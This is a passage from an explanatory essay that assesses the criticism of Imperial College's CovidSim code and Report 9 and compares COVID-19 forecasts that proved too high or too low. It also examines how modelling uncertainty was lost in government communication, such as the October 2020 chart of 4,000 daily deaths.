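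Two philosophers at the University of Kansas carried out a more careful audit. Horner and Symons (2020), in *Software engineering standards for epidemiological models*, compared the public material on CovidSim with an international standard, applied as strictly as it would be to software that controls aircraft. They found no public specification, design document, test plan or maintenance manual. The code had about 10,000 executable statements, half of them in one file. Around half of the code had an extremely large number of possible paths, and code like this tends to have more errors. The program also did little to check whether users entered plausible values.

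The lack of a specification makes verification especially hard, because a tester can't check that a program does what its designers intended without a separate statement of what they intended. Horner and Symons reject the common reply that code documents itself, because code shows what the machine will do but not whether the programmer intended it.

They also cite studies of other software, which found at least ten times as many errors in programs written without such a process. Those studies are a good reason to expect mistakes in CovidSim, but they are weaker evidence that Report 9 was wrong, because the two philosophers did not identify a mistake that changed any of its results. They could inspect only what Imperial had made public, and they acknowledge that hardly any academic software meets the standard they used.

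John Carmack, a well-known video game programmer who helped clean up the code, reported in April that it had done better under automatic analysis tools than much modern code, and that the bugs were "generally in paths that weren't enabled or hit". He was not an independent reviewer, but he had read the code more closely than most of its critics.

Ferguson argues that there was no time for formal software engineering in March 2020. That is convincing, but Imperial already had a program designed for pandemics and could have written the tests in the years before. Lack of funding is part of the reason it did not. Rosalind Eggo, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, told Times Higher Education that long-term funding for software specialists would improve the quality of scientific code.

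### What Codecheck re-ran

Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, co-founded the Codecheck project in 2019 to test whether other people can run the programs behind scientific papers. He checked the code for Report 9, and CODECHECK (2020) published his certificate on 29 May. Eglen re-ran all the simulations on a high-performance computer in his department, with help from his colleague Kacper Kornet. He then summarised the output with two scripts that Ferguson supplied.

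Eglen's figures were identical to those Ferguson had generated with the cleaned-up program. They differed slightly from those in Report 9, mostly by less than 5%. According to the certificate, they differed because the developers had removed the non-determinism and switched to slightly different population data, and because Eglen averaged ten runs, whereas the report had used one.

Averaging ten runs makes the result more informative than a simple re-run. If chance, or a fault that scrambled the random numbers, had badly distorted the published totals, the average should have been far from them.

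Eglen's check did not review the epidemiology, as the University of Cambridge noted. Chawla (2020), in *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts*, also reported in *Nature* that the check did not review the simulation's scientific accuracy. Nor did it verify that the code was correct, because a program with 4.2 typed in place of 2.4 would pass as long as it gave the same wrong answer twice. Eglen also ran the cleaned-up program, so his work could not show directly what the original had done.

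Denim had doubted whether even the original code would reproduce Report 9's numbers. Wouter Edeling, Peter Coveney and colleagues, who worked at research centres in Amsterdam, London and Poznań, ran that unpublished version and reproduced the report's results exactly, but only on Microsoft's cloud computing service. They could not get the same results on a Linux machine.

*CovidSim Report 9* (Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, 2020) gave outsiders the files they needed to regenerate the report's main tables. It was released on 1 June, eleven weeks after the report. Withholding code went against best practice but was common, although The Spectator Australia called it "a fairly unusual break from best practice". Henderson, Hickson and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility of COVID-era infectious disease models*, tried to reproduce 100 randomly chosen modelling papers released between January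 2020 and August 2022. Only 19 came with code, and only four were fully reproducible. Among the 100 most cited papers, 48 came with code and 11 were fully reproducible. By the summer of 2020, Report 9 was easier to check than most papers in its field. But it had helped to shut a country down, as hardly any of those papers had, and outsiders could not check it until the first lockdown was ten weeks old.

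### Wooldridge's assessment

Later in 2020, Michael Wooldridge, then head of computer science at Oxford, reviewed the complaints in a blog post for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. He considered four of them superficial in some sense because they concerned how the software looked: missing comments, an old-fashioned programming language, one enormous file and assumptions buried in the code. He thought the claim that identical seeds gave different results was more fundamental, because it threatened reproducibility. He concluded that the criticism of Imperial's programming habits was perhaps justified, but that later analysis seemed to show the code "was not fundamentally flawed".

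His conclusion fits the Codecheck result, but buried assumptions are more serious than the cosmetic faults. An epidemiologist who would dispute an assumption about how often people meet may never find it if it exists only as a number deep in a program.

Wooldridge also raised a problem that cleaning up the code would not solve. Researchers who build individual-based models disagree about whether these models can make quantitative predictions at all, because nobody yet knows how to validate them at a national scale. He wanted governments to build and openly test national pandemic models before the next emergency, which would cost a trivial amount compared with a day of lockdown.

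### How uncertain inputs spread into the predicted deaths

In a 2021 paper in *Nature Computational Science*, Edeling and colleagues tested the current public version of CovidSim, unmodified. They measured how much its predicted deaths changed when its inputs were somewhat wrong.

The program takes 940 input parameters, many of which play no part in COVID-19 runs. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers explored 60 of them and kept the 19 that most affected the predictions. They gave each one a plausible range, based on data or expert opinion, and treated all values within it as equally likely. Even three values for each parameter would make more than a billion combinations, so they used a method that starts with very few values and adds more only for the parameters that affect the result. They ran 3,000 simulations for each of two scenarios from Report 9, both with the full suppression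 package, including closed schools.

In the stricter scenario, R0 was 2.4 and the main measures started when intensive care admissions passed 60 a week. Report 9 predicted 8,700 deaths. Varying the inputs gave an average prediction almost twice as high, with a long tail of unlikely results reaching five or six times the published figure. The other scenario had an R0 of 2.6 and a trigger of 400 admissions, the combination for which the report predicted the most deaths under this package of measures. In both scenarios, the report's single figure was near the bottom of the 68% interval.

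The researchers compared the uncertainty in the model's inputs with the uncertainty in its outputs using the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Scenario | Average for the inputs | Average for predicted deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 of 2.4, trigger of 60 | 0.195 | 0.610 | 3.1 |
| R0 of 2.6, trigger of 400 | 0.195 | 0.387 | 2.0 |

If a typical input was uncertain by about 20%, the predicted deaths were uncertain by about 60% in the first scenario and 40% in the second. The paper's abstract gives the higher ratio as "up to 300%", meaning a factor of three.

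The ratio of three compares the combined effect of 19 uncertain inputs with the average uncertainty of one, so it is not in itself a sign of bad modelling. A simple formula that multiplied nine independent inputs, each uncertain by 20%, would also give a result uncertain by about 60%. But the ratio does mean that ministers could not assume the output was about as accurate as the inputs.

Three parameters accounted for about half of the variation in deaths in the first scenario and two-thirds in the second. One was the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, which mattered mainly at the start. The others were the delay before sick people isolated and the amount by which social distancing reduced contacts. Nobody could have measured that reduction for Britain in March 2020, because the British had never lived under such rules.

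The researchers then compared the predictions with the UK's recorded deaths, which neither scenario's range captured well. The stricter scenario clearly predicted too few deaths. In both scenarios the simulated epidemic took off too slowly, which suggests that the real epidemic had started earlier than Report 9 assumed. Readers who took the bugs as evidence that Imperial had exaggerated the danger were therefore wrong about the direction of the error, at least in these scenarios.

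This test is demanding because Britain did not follow either scenario exactly. Edeling and colleagues also held R0 and the triggers fixed within each scenario and could not change the model's structure, so the full uncertainty was wider than the range they found. The factor of three does not apply to the 510,000 deaths projected with no response, because two of the three main parameters describe measures absent from that scenario.

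Their practical objection was to relying on a single prediction. With the settings of the second scenario, one run of the program predicts about 50,000 deaths after roughly 600 days. Reasonable changes to the inputs can produce the same toll in under 200 days. A minister who saw only the single run would not have known that deaths could rise that quickly.

The programming faults seem small compared with the uncertainty about the model's inputs, which flawless code would not have removed. Cleaning up the code and averaging ten runs changed most of the published figures by less than 5%, whereas allowing for ordinary uncertainty about the inputs nearly doubled the expected deaths in one scenario.

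### A verdict on each charge

| Charge | What it concerns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The code was a mess | Readability | Largely true. This made errors harder to find, but did not make the results wrong. |
| Identical inputs gave different results | Reproducibility | True of some ways of running the early release. Imperial fixed the faults, and Codecheck found little effect on the published figures. |
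| The program lacked proper tests | Verification | True, and the most serious of the programming faults. |
| Imperial released the code late and in altered form | Openness | True. The delay was normal for the field but hard to defend for a report with this much influence. |
| The model was "totally unreliable" | Validation | Too sweeping. The death totals for suppression were much less certain than they looked, and too low. |
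| Imperial should retract every paper based on the code | All of these | Unjustified on the evidence that Denim gave. |

Retracting Report 9 would require an error large enough to overturn its conclusions, meaning one that made mitigation look far more dangerous than it was. Denim did not identify such an error, and one is unlikely because the London School's separate model agreed with the report.

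## Forecasts that missed, too high and too low

CovidSim's suppression scenarios underestimated Britain's deaths. The modellers' critics usually cite other numbers, nearly all of them too high, while the critics' opponents cite reassuring numbers that proved far too low. Both sides mix forecasts with projections.

### Sweden in 2020

Sweden never ordered its people to stay at home, so it became the usual test of projections for a country without a lockdown. Imperial's Report 12, from late March 2020, projected about 35,000 Swedish deaths in the first wave under "social distancing of the whole population", the scenario that Wood and colleagues consider closest to what Sweden did. Medical Xpress' *Another 3,000 COVID-19 deaths likely in Sweden* (2020) reports 5,646 deaths there by 21 July, so the projection was about six times too high.

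Ferguson replied that Swedes cut their contacts enough to belong under the suppression scenario. That explains why the forecast missed, but it still missed, because an official in Stockholm who chose a scenario by its name in March 2020 would have picked the wrong one.

That spring, a separate group adapted the Imperial model to Sweden and projected far more deaths, with a median of 96,000 under the existing strategy and a 95% interval of 52,000 to 183,000. The group also expected demand for intensive care in May to be more than 40 times normal capacity. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* compares these projections with fewer than 5,000 deaths by 18 June, about a tenth of the interval's lower bound, and at least a fifth of intensive care capacity unused at the peak.

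This projection was too high even allowing for different behaviour. *Imperial College Model Applied to Sweden Yields Preposterous Results*, in The Daily Economy, pointed out that the group projected 10,000 to 20,000 deaths by 1 May even under the strictest lockdown it considered. Sweden had far fewer by late July without any lockdown. The headline was unfair to Imperial, whose own figure was little more than a third of 96,000, but both figures were far too high.

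The Swedish government kept to its policy, and its Public Health Agency then erred in the opposite direction by forecasting too few deaths. In July 2020 the agency considered another 3,000 deaths likely. Its worst of three scenarios projected a little over 5,800 more deaths, which would have brought the total to about 11,500. Sweden passed that total the following winter.

### "Almost inevitable": July 2021

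On 18 July 2021, the day before England lifted most of its remaining legal limits on social contact, Ferguson told the BBC's Andrew Marr that 100,000 cases a day in the UK were "almost inevitable". He was much less sure about 200,000. Daily cases were then around 50,000 and rising.

The doubling did not happen. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* dates the peak in cases to 17 July, the day before he spoke. By early August the daily count had roughly halved. The UK first reported more than 100,000 cases in a day on 22 December, when Omicron was spreading.

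This is the clearest miss among the forecasts that were too high. Everyone knew that England would reopen the next morning, so Ferguson's forecast was not conditional on reopening, and the phrase "almost inevitable" expressed little doubt. He later told The Times that he was happy to be wrong if it was "in the right direction", and he suggested that the European football championship had temporarily raised contacts. School holidays, warm weather and the large number of people whom the NHS app had told to isolate probably contributed to the miss as well. All of these factors were public knowledge on 18 July, a week after the tournament ended.

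The government reopened as planned, so the forecast cost the public no liberty.

### The hospital scenarios of autumn 2021

In September 2021, modelling for SAGE suggested that daily hospital admissions in England could reach 2,000 to 7,000 within about a month. The range depended on how far R rose as people returned to offices and classrooms. Admissions stayed at around 1,000 a day or fewer until Omicron arrived.

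A modest change in R can produce a range this wide. Suppose hospitals admit 800 people a day and each infection leads to the next after about five and a half days. After a month, daily admissions would still be 800 if R were 1, but about 7,000 if R were 1.5. R did not rise that far, but the modellers had not said it would, so the outcome shows an error only by people who treated the range as a forecast for October.

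Ministers chose to rely on booster vaccinations and kept a "Plan B" of masks, home working and Covid passes in reserve.

### Omicron

By mid-December 2021 Omicron was doubling every two or three days, and Plan B was in force in England. On 19 December SPI-M-O advised that a short, early intervention could keep hospital numbers below the level at which care would suffer, and that later measures might have to last longer and could still come too late. Wood and colleagues read this advice as strongly suggesting that a fourth lockdown was urgently needed.

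The advice relied on work from two universities. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine assumed that Omicron was as severe as Delta, the variant it was replacing. Its scenarios for England ranged from about 25,000 to 75,000 deaths between December and April, depending on how well the virus escaped immunity and how well boosters worked. Warwick's modellers also varied severity, including cases in which Omicron was half or a tenth as severe as Delta, so their results covered a far wider range.

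The cabinet met on 20 December and imposed no further restrictions on England, while the other three nations tightened their rules around Christmas. England's hospitals had about 17,000 Covid patients at the January peak, half as many as a year before. According to Wood and colleagues, the outcome fell in the lower part of the range for Warwick's scenario that assumed a tenth of Delta's severity. They add that SPI-M-O had not presented this scenario as credible.

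The severity assumption, which people usually blame, explains only part of the miss. On 23 December the UK Health Security Agency estimated that people with Omicron were 50% to 70% less likely to be admitted to hospital than people with Delta, which makes Omicron 30% to 50% as severe. But Warwick's range was too high even when Omicron was assumed to be 50% as severe as Delta, and most of it was still too high at 10%, which was milder than Omicron really was. So the modellers must have got something else wrong too. They may have projected too many infections, since many people cancelled their plans before Christmas without being ordered to.

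Wood and colleagues also suspect that SPI-M-O gave Warwick's results less weight because they were so uncertain. The London School's range looked more informative because it was narrower, but Wood and colleagues think it was narrow largely because the model left out the very wide uncertainty about how protection against transmission relates to protection against hospital treatment.

The London School's scenarios were more accurate on deaths. The Covid Inquiry counted more than 30,000 deaths in the Omicron period, but that figure covers more months than the scenarios and the whole UK, and it includes some people who died of other causes. Allowing for those differences, the real toll was near the bottom of the published range or somewhat below it.

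### Graham Medley and Fraser Nelson

The day before SPI-M-O issued this advice, its co-chair Graham Medley argued about the scenarios on Twitter with Fraser Nelson, then editor of The Spectator. Nelson asked why the London School had not modelled a milder Omicron. Analysts at JP Morgan had adjusted the School's figures for lower severity and concluded that hospitals could cope without new restrictions.

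"What would be the point of that?" Medley replied. He said that modellers generally model what they are asked to, and that decision-makers are mostly interested in situations that require a decision. Nelson concluded that the committee modelled only bad outcomes and left out equally likely ones that needed no restrictions.

Nelson was wrong about "only", since Warwick had modelled a much milder virus. Medley's reasoning makes sense for some questions, such as which restrictions would protect hospitals in a severe wave, where a mild scenario adds nothing. But in December 2021 ministers had to decide whether to restrict people at all, and that depended on how likely a severe wave was. A minister who sees five bad scenarios and no mild ones may reasonably think a bad outcome is nearly certain, although nobody has said so.

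The exchange also suggests an explanation other than bias for the overshoot in the later comparison. If officials request scenarios because they are bad, most outcomes will be milder than most scenarios even if every modeller has sound beliefs about what will happen, so the overshoot is poor evidence that the modellers were biased. But a newspaper reader who saw the graphs without this explanation had good reason to feel misled.

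### Ten thousand American deaths, and forty thousand

The best-known low number comes from John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist known for criticizing unreliable medical research. On 17 March 2020, in *A fiasco in the making*, an essay for the medical news site STAT, he criticized governments for making major decisions without knowing how many people had the virus. He thought the fatality rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 1%. To illustrate, he used a rate of 0.3%, based on the Diamond Princess cruise ship, and supposed that 1% of Americans became infected. This gave 3.3 million infections and about 10,000 deaths, which he said would be "buried within the noise" of deaths from flu-like illness.

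The United States had recorded 336,802 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020, according to *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*. The toll later passed a million.

Ioannidis has since said that he chose 10,000 US deaths as one of two extremes to show how little anyone knew. The other extreme was 40 million deaths worldwide, if 60% of people caught the virus and 1% of those died. The same assumptions would mean about 2 million deaths in the United States, and the real US toll lies between 10,000 and 2 million. Scientific American's *The Ioannidis Affair* described the essay much as Ioannidis has, although the magazine's editors later attached a correction for errors and omissions in the article.

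Jonathan Howard, a neurologist writing for Science-Based Medicine, points out that Ioannidis introduced the essay's pessimistic extreme with the words "which I do not espouse" but attached no such warning to the optimistic one. The optimistic extreme's weak assumption was that only 1% of people would be infected. About 20% of the people on the ship he used for the fatality rate had caught the virus, and putting 20% into the same calculation gives 200,000 deaths.

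Three weeks later Ioannidis made an actual forecast. CNN and the Washington Post quoted him on 9 April as saying that his informed estimate, based on limited data, was "fewer than 40,000 deaths this season in the USA". The country passed 40,000 deaths before the end of April and had about 122,700 by 30 June.

These numbers did not stop the American lockdowns, which most states had imposed by early April, but they gave opponents a distinguished source to cite.

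### The Oxford study

On 24 March 2020, the first full day of the British lockdown, the Financial Times reported that the virus might already have infected half the UK population. The story was based on a paper by José Lourenço, Sunetra Gupta and colleagues at Oxford, who had fitted a simple epidemic model to the first deaths in Britain and Italy.

Researchers cannot work out the size of an epidemic from early deaths alone. Two hundred deaths could mean 20,000 infections some weeks earlier if one infected person in a hundred dies, or 2 million if one in ten thousand dies. The Oxford team showed that very different combinations of infection numbers and death rates fitted the British deaths about equally well. In the combinations the team presented, between a third and two-thirds of the population had already caught the virus by 19 March. If so, the disease was much milder than Imperial thought,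 and the virus would soon run out of people to infect.

The team called for antibody surveys to find out whether this had happened, and did not say that it had. Imperial researchers surveyed England that summer and found antibodies in about 6% of adults.

Like Ioannidis, Gupta later made a bolder claim. In an interview with the website UnHerd on 21 May, she said that the epidemic was on its way out in Britain and put the fatality rate below one in 1,000, probably closer to one in 10,000. Deaths already recorded ruled out the lower figure. At that rate, at most 6,700 people in Britain would have died even if everyone had caught the virus, and the official count that day was above 36,000.

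### Fewer than 20,000 British deaths

Government officials were also too hopeful. On 17 March 2020 Patrick Vallance told MPs that keeping deaths to 20,000 or below would be a good outcome, though still a horrible one. Stephen Powis, the medical director of NHS England, said on 28 March that the country would have done very well if deaths stayed below 20,000. Hospital deaths alone passed that number on 25 April.

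Neither man called 20,000 the likely result, so it was closer to a target than a forecast. Ferguson came nearer to a forecast when he gave MPs the same figure on 25 March. Truth or Fiction records that at the same hearing he was "reasonably confident" the health service would cope with the peak. He knew much more about the number of beds than about the number of people already infected, and he was right about the peak. Intensive care units in England stayed within their expanded capacity that spring.

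| Claim | Kind of claim | What happened | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 first-wave deaths in Sweden | Projection | Fewer than 6,000 | Sweden did not lock down |
| 100,000 UK cases a day, July 2021 | Forecast, "almost inevitable" | Cases fell from about 50,000 | England reopened |
| 2,000 to 7,000 admissions a day, autumn 2021 | Projection | About 1,000 or fewer | England held Plan B in reserve |
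| Omicron hospital scenarios | Projection | Below nearly all of them | England kept Plan B and did not lock down |
| 10,000 US deaths | Illustration | 336,802 by the end of 2020 | Most states locked down |
| Fewer than 40,000 US deaths "this season" | Forecast | About 122,700 by 30 June | Most states had already locked down |
| A third to two-thirds of the UK infected by March 2020 | Projection | About 6% of adults in England had antibodies by summer | The UK stayed in lockdown |
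| 20,000 UK deaths or fewer | Target | Passed in April 2020 | The UK was already in lockdown |

### Twelve causes of failure

In June 2020 Ioannidis and two statisticians published *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020), a general criticism of the modellers. It listed twelve causes of the failure: poor data, wrong assumptions, estimates too sensitive to small errors, neglect of features such as age, weak past evidence about interventions, secrecy, mistakes, results that varied from run to run, attention to only one or two kinds of harm, missing expertise, groupthink and selective reporting.

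The examples in their tables were all forecasts they judged too high. New York had expected to need up to 140,000 hospital beds and 40,000 in intensive care, but on 10 April it was using 18,569 and 4,908. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital had projected more than 23,000 deaths in Georgia within a month of its reopening, but 896 people died. The paper's first version, dated 11 June, did not mention that one of its authors had forecast fewer than 40,000 American deaths.

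Six days later, in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman suggested that "Our forecasting for COVID-19 has failed" might have been a better title for the paper. He also thought that the problems the paper listed had all arisen in a disputed Stanford antibody study that Ioannidis had co-authored. Gelman disclosed that he had worked with one of the Imperial modellers. In a version of the paper dated 25 June, Ioannidis called his forecast "so wrong" in a box headed "a fool's confession", and blamed himself mainly for "behaving like an expert".

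His other reasons were that he had not allowed for a broader official definition of a Covid death or for delays in weekend reporting, and had not imagined that nursing homes would be left unprotected. Howard objects that none of these is an admission of underestimating the virus. The paper's own numbers support the objection. Ioannidis and colleagues attribute 42% to 52% of American deaths to nursing homes and similar places. Excluding half of the 122,700 deaths by the end of June still leaves more than 60,000, well above his limit for the whole population.

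Several of the twelve causes, most clearly poor data, apply both to forecasts that were too high and to those that were too low. On 25 January 2020 Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist who sat on SPI-M-O, warned Scotland's Chief Medical Officer that the virus could triple the country's death rate over a year. He had used the World Health Organization's figures, with R0 at 2 and a fatality rate of 4%. In evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), he explained that the 4% later fell to about 1% because China had not been counting mild infections. Missing deaths, such as those in American nursing homes in early April, have the opposite effect and make a disease look too mild.

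Wrong assumptions also cut both ways, even when they concern the same thing. Ioannidis and colleagues share the objection of Wood and colleagues to models that leave out most differences between individuals. Wood and colleagues measure the effect with a formula for x, the share of people infected by the end of an uncontrolled epidemic:

x = 1 − [1 + (λ − 1) × R0 × x]^(−1/(λ − 1))

Here λ measures how much people differ in how easily they catch the virus or in how many contacts they have. As λ approaches 1, the formula describes identical people. Wood and colleagues estimate that the models SAGE used, which let contacts vary only with age, correspond to a λ of about 1.2. With Report 9's R0 of 2.4, that gives x = 80%, close to the report's 81%. For England and Scotland, they cite Gabriela Gomes and colleagues' estimate that λ is 2.9, which gives 44%. On this reasoning, leaving out individual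 differences nearly doubled the projected size of the epidemic.

But scientists who gave these differences a large role also made forecasts that missed. In summer 2020, Gomes and colleagues estimated that infections in several European countries would stop growing, even without restrictions, once 10% to 20% of people were immune. London was already at about that level, and it still had a severe second wave.

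Specialists in infectious disease also made forecasts that missed. Ioannidis and colleagues blame modellers who know too little about the subject, but Ferguson and Medley had spent their careers on it, and Ioannidis is himself certified in the field. The first version of the Ioannidis paper misattributed a prediction of up to 150,000 British deaths from BSE, or "mad cow disease", to foot-and-mouth disease, which affects livestock. The second version corrected this but said in one passage that New York had expected to need 140,000 intensive care beds, although the paper's own table gave that number for all hospital beds.

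Some of the twelve listed causes do not make forecasts inaccurate. A model that leaves out cancelled cancer treatment may lead ministers to a bad decision, but the omission cannot make its forecast of Covid deaths wrong. Secrecy only makes errors harder for others to find. The list also leaves out people's tendency to act on their own fears before anyone orders them to, which probably mattered most in Sweden and may have mattered with Omicron.

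### Did the errors mainly run one way?

Readers will conclude that scientists exaggerate if they remember the forecasts for Sweden, July 2021 and Omicron, and that scientists were complacent if they remember the forecasts of 10,000 American deaths and a toll below 20,000, or the suggestion that half of Britain was already infected. Both selections are accurate, and people still publish them. In April 2026 Science-Based Medicine ran another collection of what Ioannidis and two other lockdown critics had said six years before. Wood and colleagues offer Sweden and Omicron as two "discerning tests" of what the models predicted without lockdowns, but do not compare them with Bulgaria's two deadly waves.

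Quoting only one end of a range can make a forecaster look wrong as effectively as picking which forecast to cite. Gelman describes how the columnist John Fund made Ferguson's forecasts of earlier epidemics look absurd by quoting only their upper bounds, which outcomes should rarely reach if the forecasts are sound. Ioannidis's critics do something similar when they quote his figure of 10,000 without the rest of his range, though he had made this easier by rejecting the other end himself.

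Whether a forecast looks wrong can also depend on when it is checked. Ioannidis and colleagues included a forecast by Ashish Jha of Harvard in their table of failed forecasts. On 10 June 2020, Jha had said that the United States would pass 200,000 deaths sometime in September, even if the daily toll of 800 to 1,000 did not rise. By late June the toll had fallen to about 600 a day, and his forecast looked too high. In the journal version that August, Ioannidis and colleagues noted that daily deaths had increased again, but they kept Jha's forecast in the table. The country passed 200,000 deaths on 22 September, as Jha had forecast.

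A fairer method is to collect forecasts before the outcome and score all of them. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, an American project, has collected weekly forecasts from more than 100 models since April 2020, according to *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*. *A Quantitative Evaluation of COVID-19 Epidemiological Models* found that these models missed abrupt changes in case numbers, such as those of July and November 2020. In the UK in summer 2021, most of the methods compared in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* at first predicted too large a rise in deaths. Four weeks after cases peaked, all of them began to predict too few deaths, because they projected a fall that did not come. Short-term forecasts tend to continue the recent trend, so they are too high when a wave turns down and too low when one takes off.

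In the cases described here, the government's advisers made longer-range forecasts that were too low in spring 2020, when they did not realise how far the epidemic had already spread. Their forecasts were too high in 2021, when vaccines and cautious behaviour held infections down better than they had assumed. The critics, Ioannidis and Gupta, were too low each time. But people remember these cases because the forecasts missed badly, so such cases cannot show how often either group was wrong.

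High projections of what would happen without a lockdown are also easier to prove wrong than right. If the government does nothing and the wave stays small, everyone can see the miss. If the wave grows as projected, ministers usually lock down, and the projection is never fully tested. In September 2020 SAGE advised a short lockdown and Boris Johnson declined. Hospital admissions then rose for weeks until he ordered one from 5 November, so nobody found out how many people would have died without it. Lockdowns can't excuse the forecasts that were too low, because a lockdown could only help a low forecast come true.

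## How uncertainty was lost between the model and the public

Boris Johnson announced the November lockdown on television on 31 October 2020, just after his advisers had shown a chart on which one line rose above 4,000 deaths a day. Viewers could not find out how seriously the modellers took that line. Most people learned about such models from a press conference, a summary or a headline, and each retelling could leave out some of the uncertainty in the original.

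Overconfidence can enter at any stage. Suppose a model projects between 500 and 4,000 deaths. If uncertainty about its inputs and structure justifies a range of 100 to 8,000, the projected range is too narrow. If the range is sound but the modeller tells a reporter that 2,000 deaths are almost certain, the modeller is overconfident. If the modeller reports the range accurately but a government department announces that 2,000 people will die, the department has introduced the overconfidence.

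CovidSim's single figures for deaths under suppression are an example of an overconfident model, and Neil Ferguson's use of "almost inevitable" in July 2021 is an example of an overconfident scientist. An institution's overconfidence is easier to prove, because we can compare its summary with the document it summarises without waiting for the outcome.

### Where the 4,000 came from

The chart showed four modelling groups' scenarios for daily deaths in England over the winter. SPI-M-O explained the scenarios' origin in *Long term winter scenarios preparatory working analysis* (2020), a note dated the day of the press conference. The groups had run them between 9 and 19 October to help the government prepare a new reasonable worst case. They set R at 1.3 to 1.5, its level in late September and early October, and assumed that winter would raise transmission by about 10%. They included no measures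 beyond those of early October, so they left out the three tiers of local restrictions that began mid-month. SPI-M-O warned in the note that models are "quantitatively very uncertain" beyond six weeks.

By 31 October the calculations were 12 to 22 days old, and the government's latest estimate of R was 1.1 to 1.3. A difference of 0.2 in R has a large effect over a winter. If each infection leads to the next in five and a half days, infections multiply by about 30 in eight weeks when R is 1.4, but only by about 6 when R is 1.2, before growing immunity slows the spread.

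The lockdown made the winter peaks impossible to test, but the start of each curve could be checked immediately. Howdon and Heneghan (2020) did this in *SAGE models overestimation of deaths* on 2 November, reading the values for 1 November off the chart. The table lists their readings with the peaks, which for the three lower curves come from Reaction's *What's all the fuss about?*

| Group | Peak deaths a day | Deaths on 1 November, read off the chart |
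|---|---|---|
| Cambridge and Public Health England | Over 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Imperial | 2,700 | 486 |
| London School | 2,000 | 266 |
| Warwick | 1,900 | 234 |
| Recorded deaths | | Just over 200 |

Two of the four curves were close to the number of deaths reported, and the highest was about five times too high. Late reports of deaths would have narrowed that gap a little. Leaving the tiers out of the model can't explain much of it, because most people who died on 1 November had caught the virus before the tiers began. So the Cambridge curve already overestimated current deaths when Patrick Vallance showed it.

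The Cambridge group had noticed that its numbers were too high. Howdon and Heneghan tracked the changes in a separate short-term forecast that the group published and regularly updated. On 12 October the group forecast 588 deaths for 30 October. By 28 October it was forecasting only 241 for 5 November. The short-term forecast extended about two weeks ahead, so it could not have replaced the winter curve on the slide, but it was a good reason to leave that curve out.

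### What viewers saw and heard

The slide did label the curves "early SPI-M working analysis" and warn in capitals that they were scenarios, "not predictions or forecasts" (UK Government, *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference*, 2020). Vallance also told viewers that the six-week projections on the following slides were more certain.

But the slide's title was "England daily deaths if no changes in policy or behaviour". A viewer on 31 October would take this to mean no changes from that day on. The modellers had meant no changes since early October, and by the end of the month millions of people were living under new restrictions. Viewers could not have learned from a general warning about scenarios that one of the assumptions was already false.

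In *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)*, Johnson (2020) said that the scientists' models "now suggest" that without action "we could see deaths in this country running at several thousand a day". He kept the "could" and the condition but left out that the curves were weeks old, that they differed by a factor of two and that the modellers had deliberately made them pessimistic.

He also said that the virus was spreading faster than in his advisers' reasonable worst-case scenario. This was true of an older scenario, which was easy to exceed because it had assumed that infections would stay flat throughout October. According to The Independent, SPI-M-O had reported by 7 October that infections and hospital admissions in England were already above it. Viewers could not tell that there were two worst-case scenarios, the old one and a draft of a new one whose highest curve was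 far above the recorded deaths.

### The advisers before MPs

Vallance and Chris Whitty defended the chart before the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 3 November. Vallance called the Cambridge curve an outlier. He said he had presented the chart as an older scenario and regretted it if that had been unclear. He would not accept that the model was discredited.

Whitty said he had never used anything that looked more than six weeks ahead to advise a minister. Jeremy Hunt, a former health secretary, asked why a chart that was not reliable enough for ministers was reliable enough for the public. Vallance replied that the Prime Minister had seen it too. Hunt also quoted the statistician David Spiegelhalter, who had said that day he was "disappointed that graph was shown".

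Vallance said he showed it for the sake of openness, so that people could see what the modellers were looking at. Whitty added that the committee kept asking for more data and then complained of getting too much. Their defence was reasonable, because the slides had already leaked to the BBC and refusing to discuss them would have looked like concealment. But openness also required publishing the assumptions behind the curves, which the government had not yet done.

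Carol Monaghan, another MP, objected that Vallance used "scenario" and "prediction" interchangeably. Her example was a chart from 21 September that showed cases doubling until they reached about 50,000 a day. Vallance insisted that the chart was not a prediction, but then told MPs that its numbers had turned out "just about exactly" right. Yet by his own account, infections had reached that level from a higher base, without doubling as the chart assumed. Aaron Bell compared another figure from the same date with the outcome. SAGE had considered that hospital admissions might reach 3,000 a day by the end of October, but on 28 October there were 1,442.

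Whitty argued that the case for a lockdown did not depend on the 4,000 figure. He relied mainly on counts of patients in English hospitals, which had risen from 536 on 7 September to more than 2,500 at the start of October and more than 10,000 by the day of the hearing. From the start of October, the count had doubled twice in about a month. Ferguson gave a similar rate in the Science Media Centre's *expert comment about one of the graphs shown*, with admissions doubling every 17 days. He said that even with the tiers, the second wave was set to exceed the first in deaths and hospital demand.

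This is good evidence that England had a serious problem, but the difference between 1,000 and 4,000 deaths a day still mattered. Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, pointed out that the NHS had coped with the April peak of around 1,000. Ministers could weigh the lockdown against its economic costs if the NHS could cope again, but they had hardly any choice if it was going to collapse. The chart therefore misled people about the question MPs were due to vote on the next day.

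### The slides that the government corrected

The government corrected two slides from the press conference, both showing the six-week projections that Vallance had told people to rely on. It did not correct the 4,000 chart.

AOL's *Government criticised after errors emerge in key Covid-19 projections* (2020) reports that the original slide showed hospital admissions reaching nearly 9,000 a day by 8 December at the top of the range, which was cut to just over 6,000 in the version reissued on 3 November. City AM's *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown* reports that the top of the range for daily deaths fell from 1,500 to just under 1,000.

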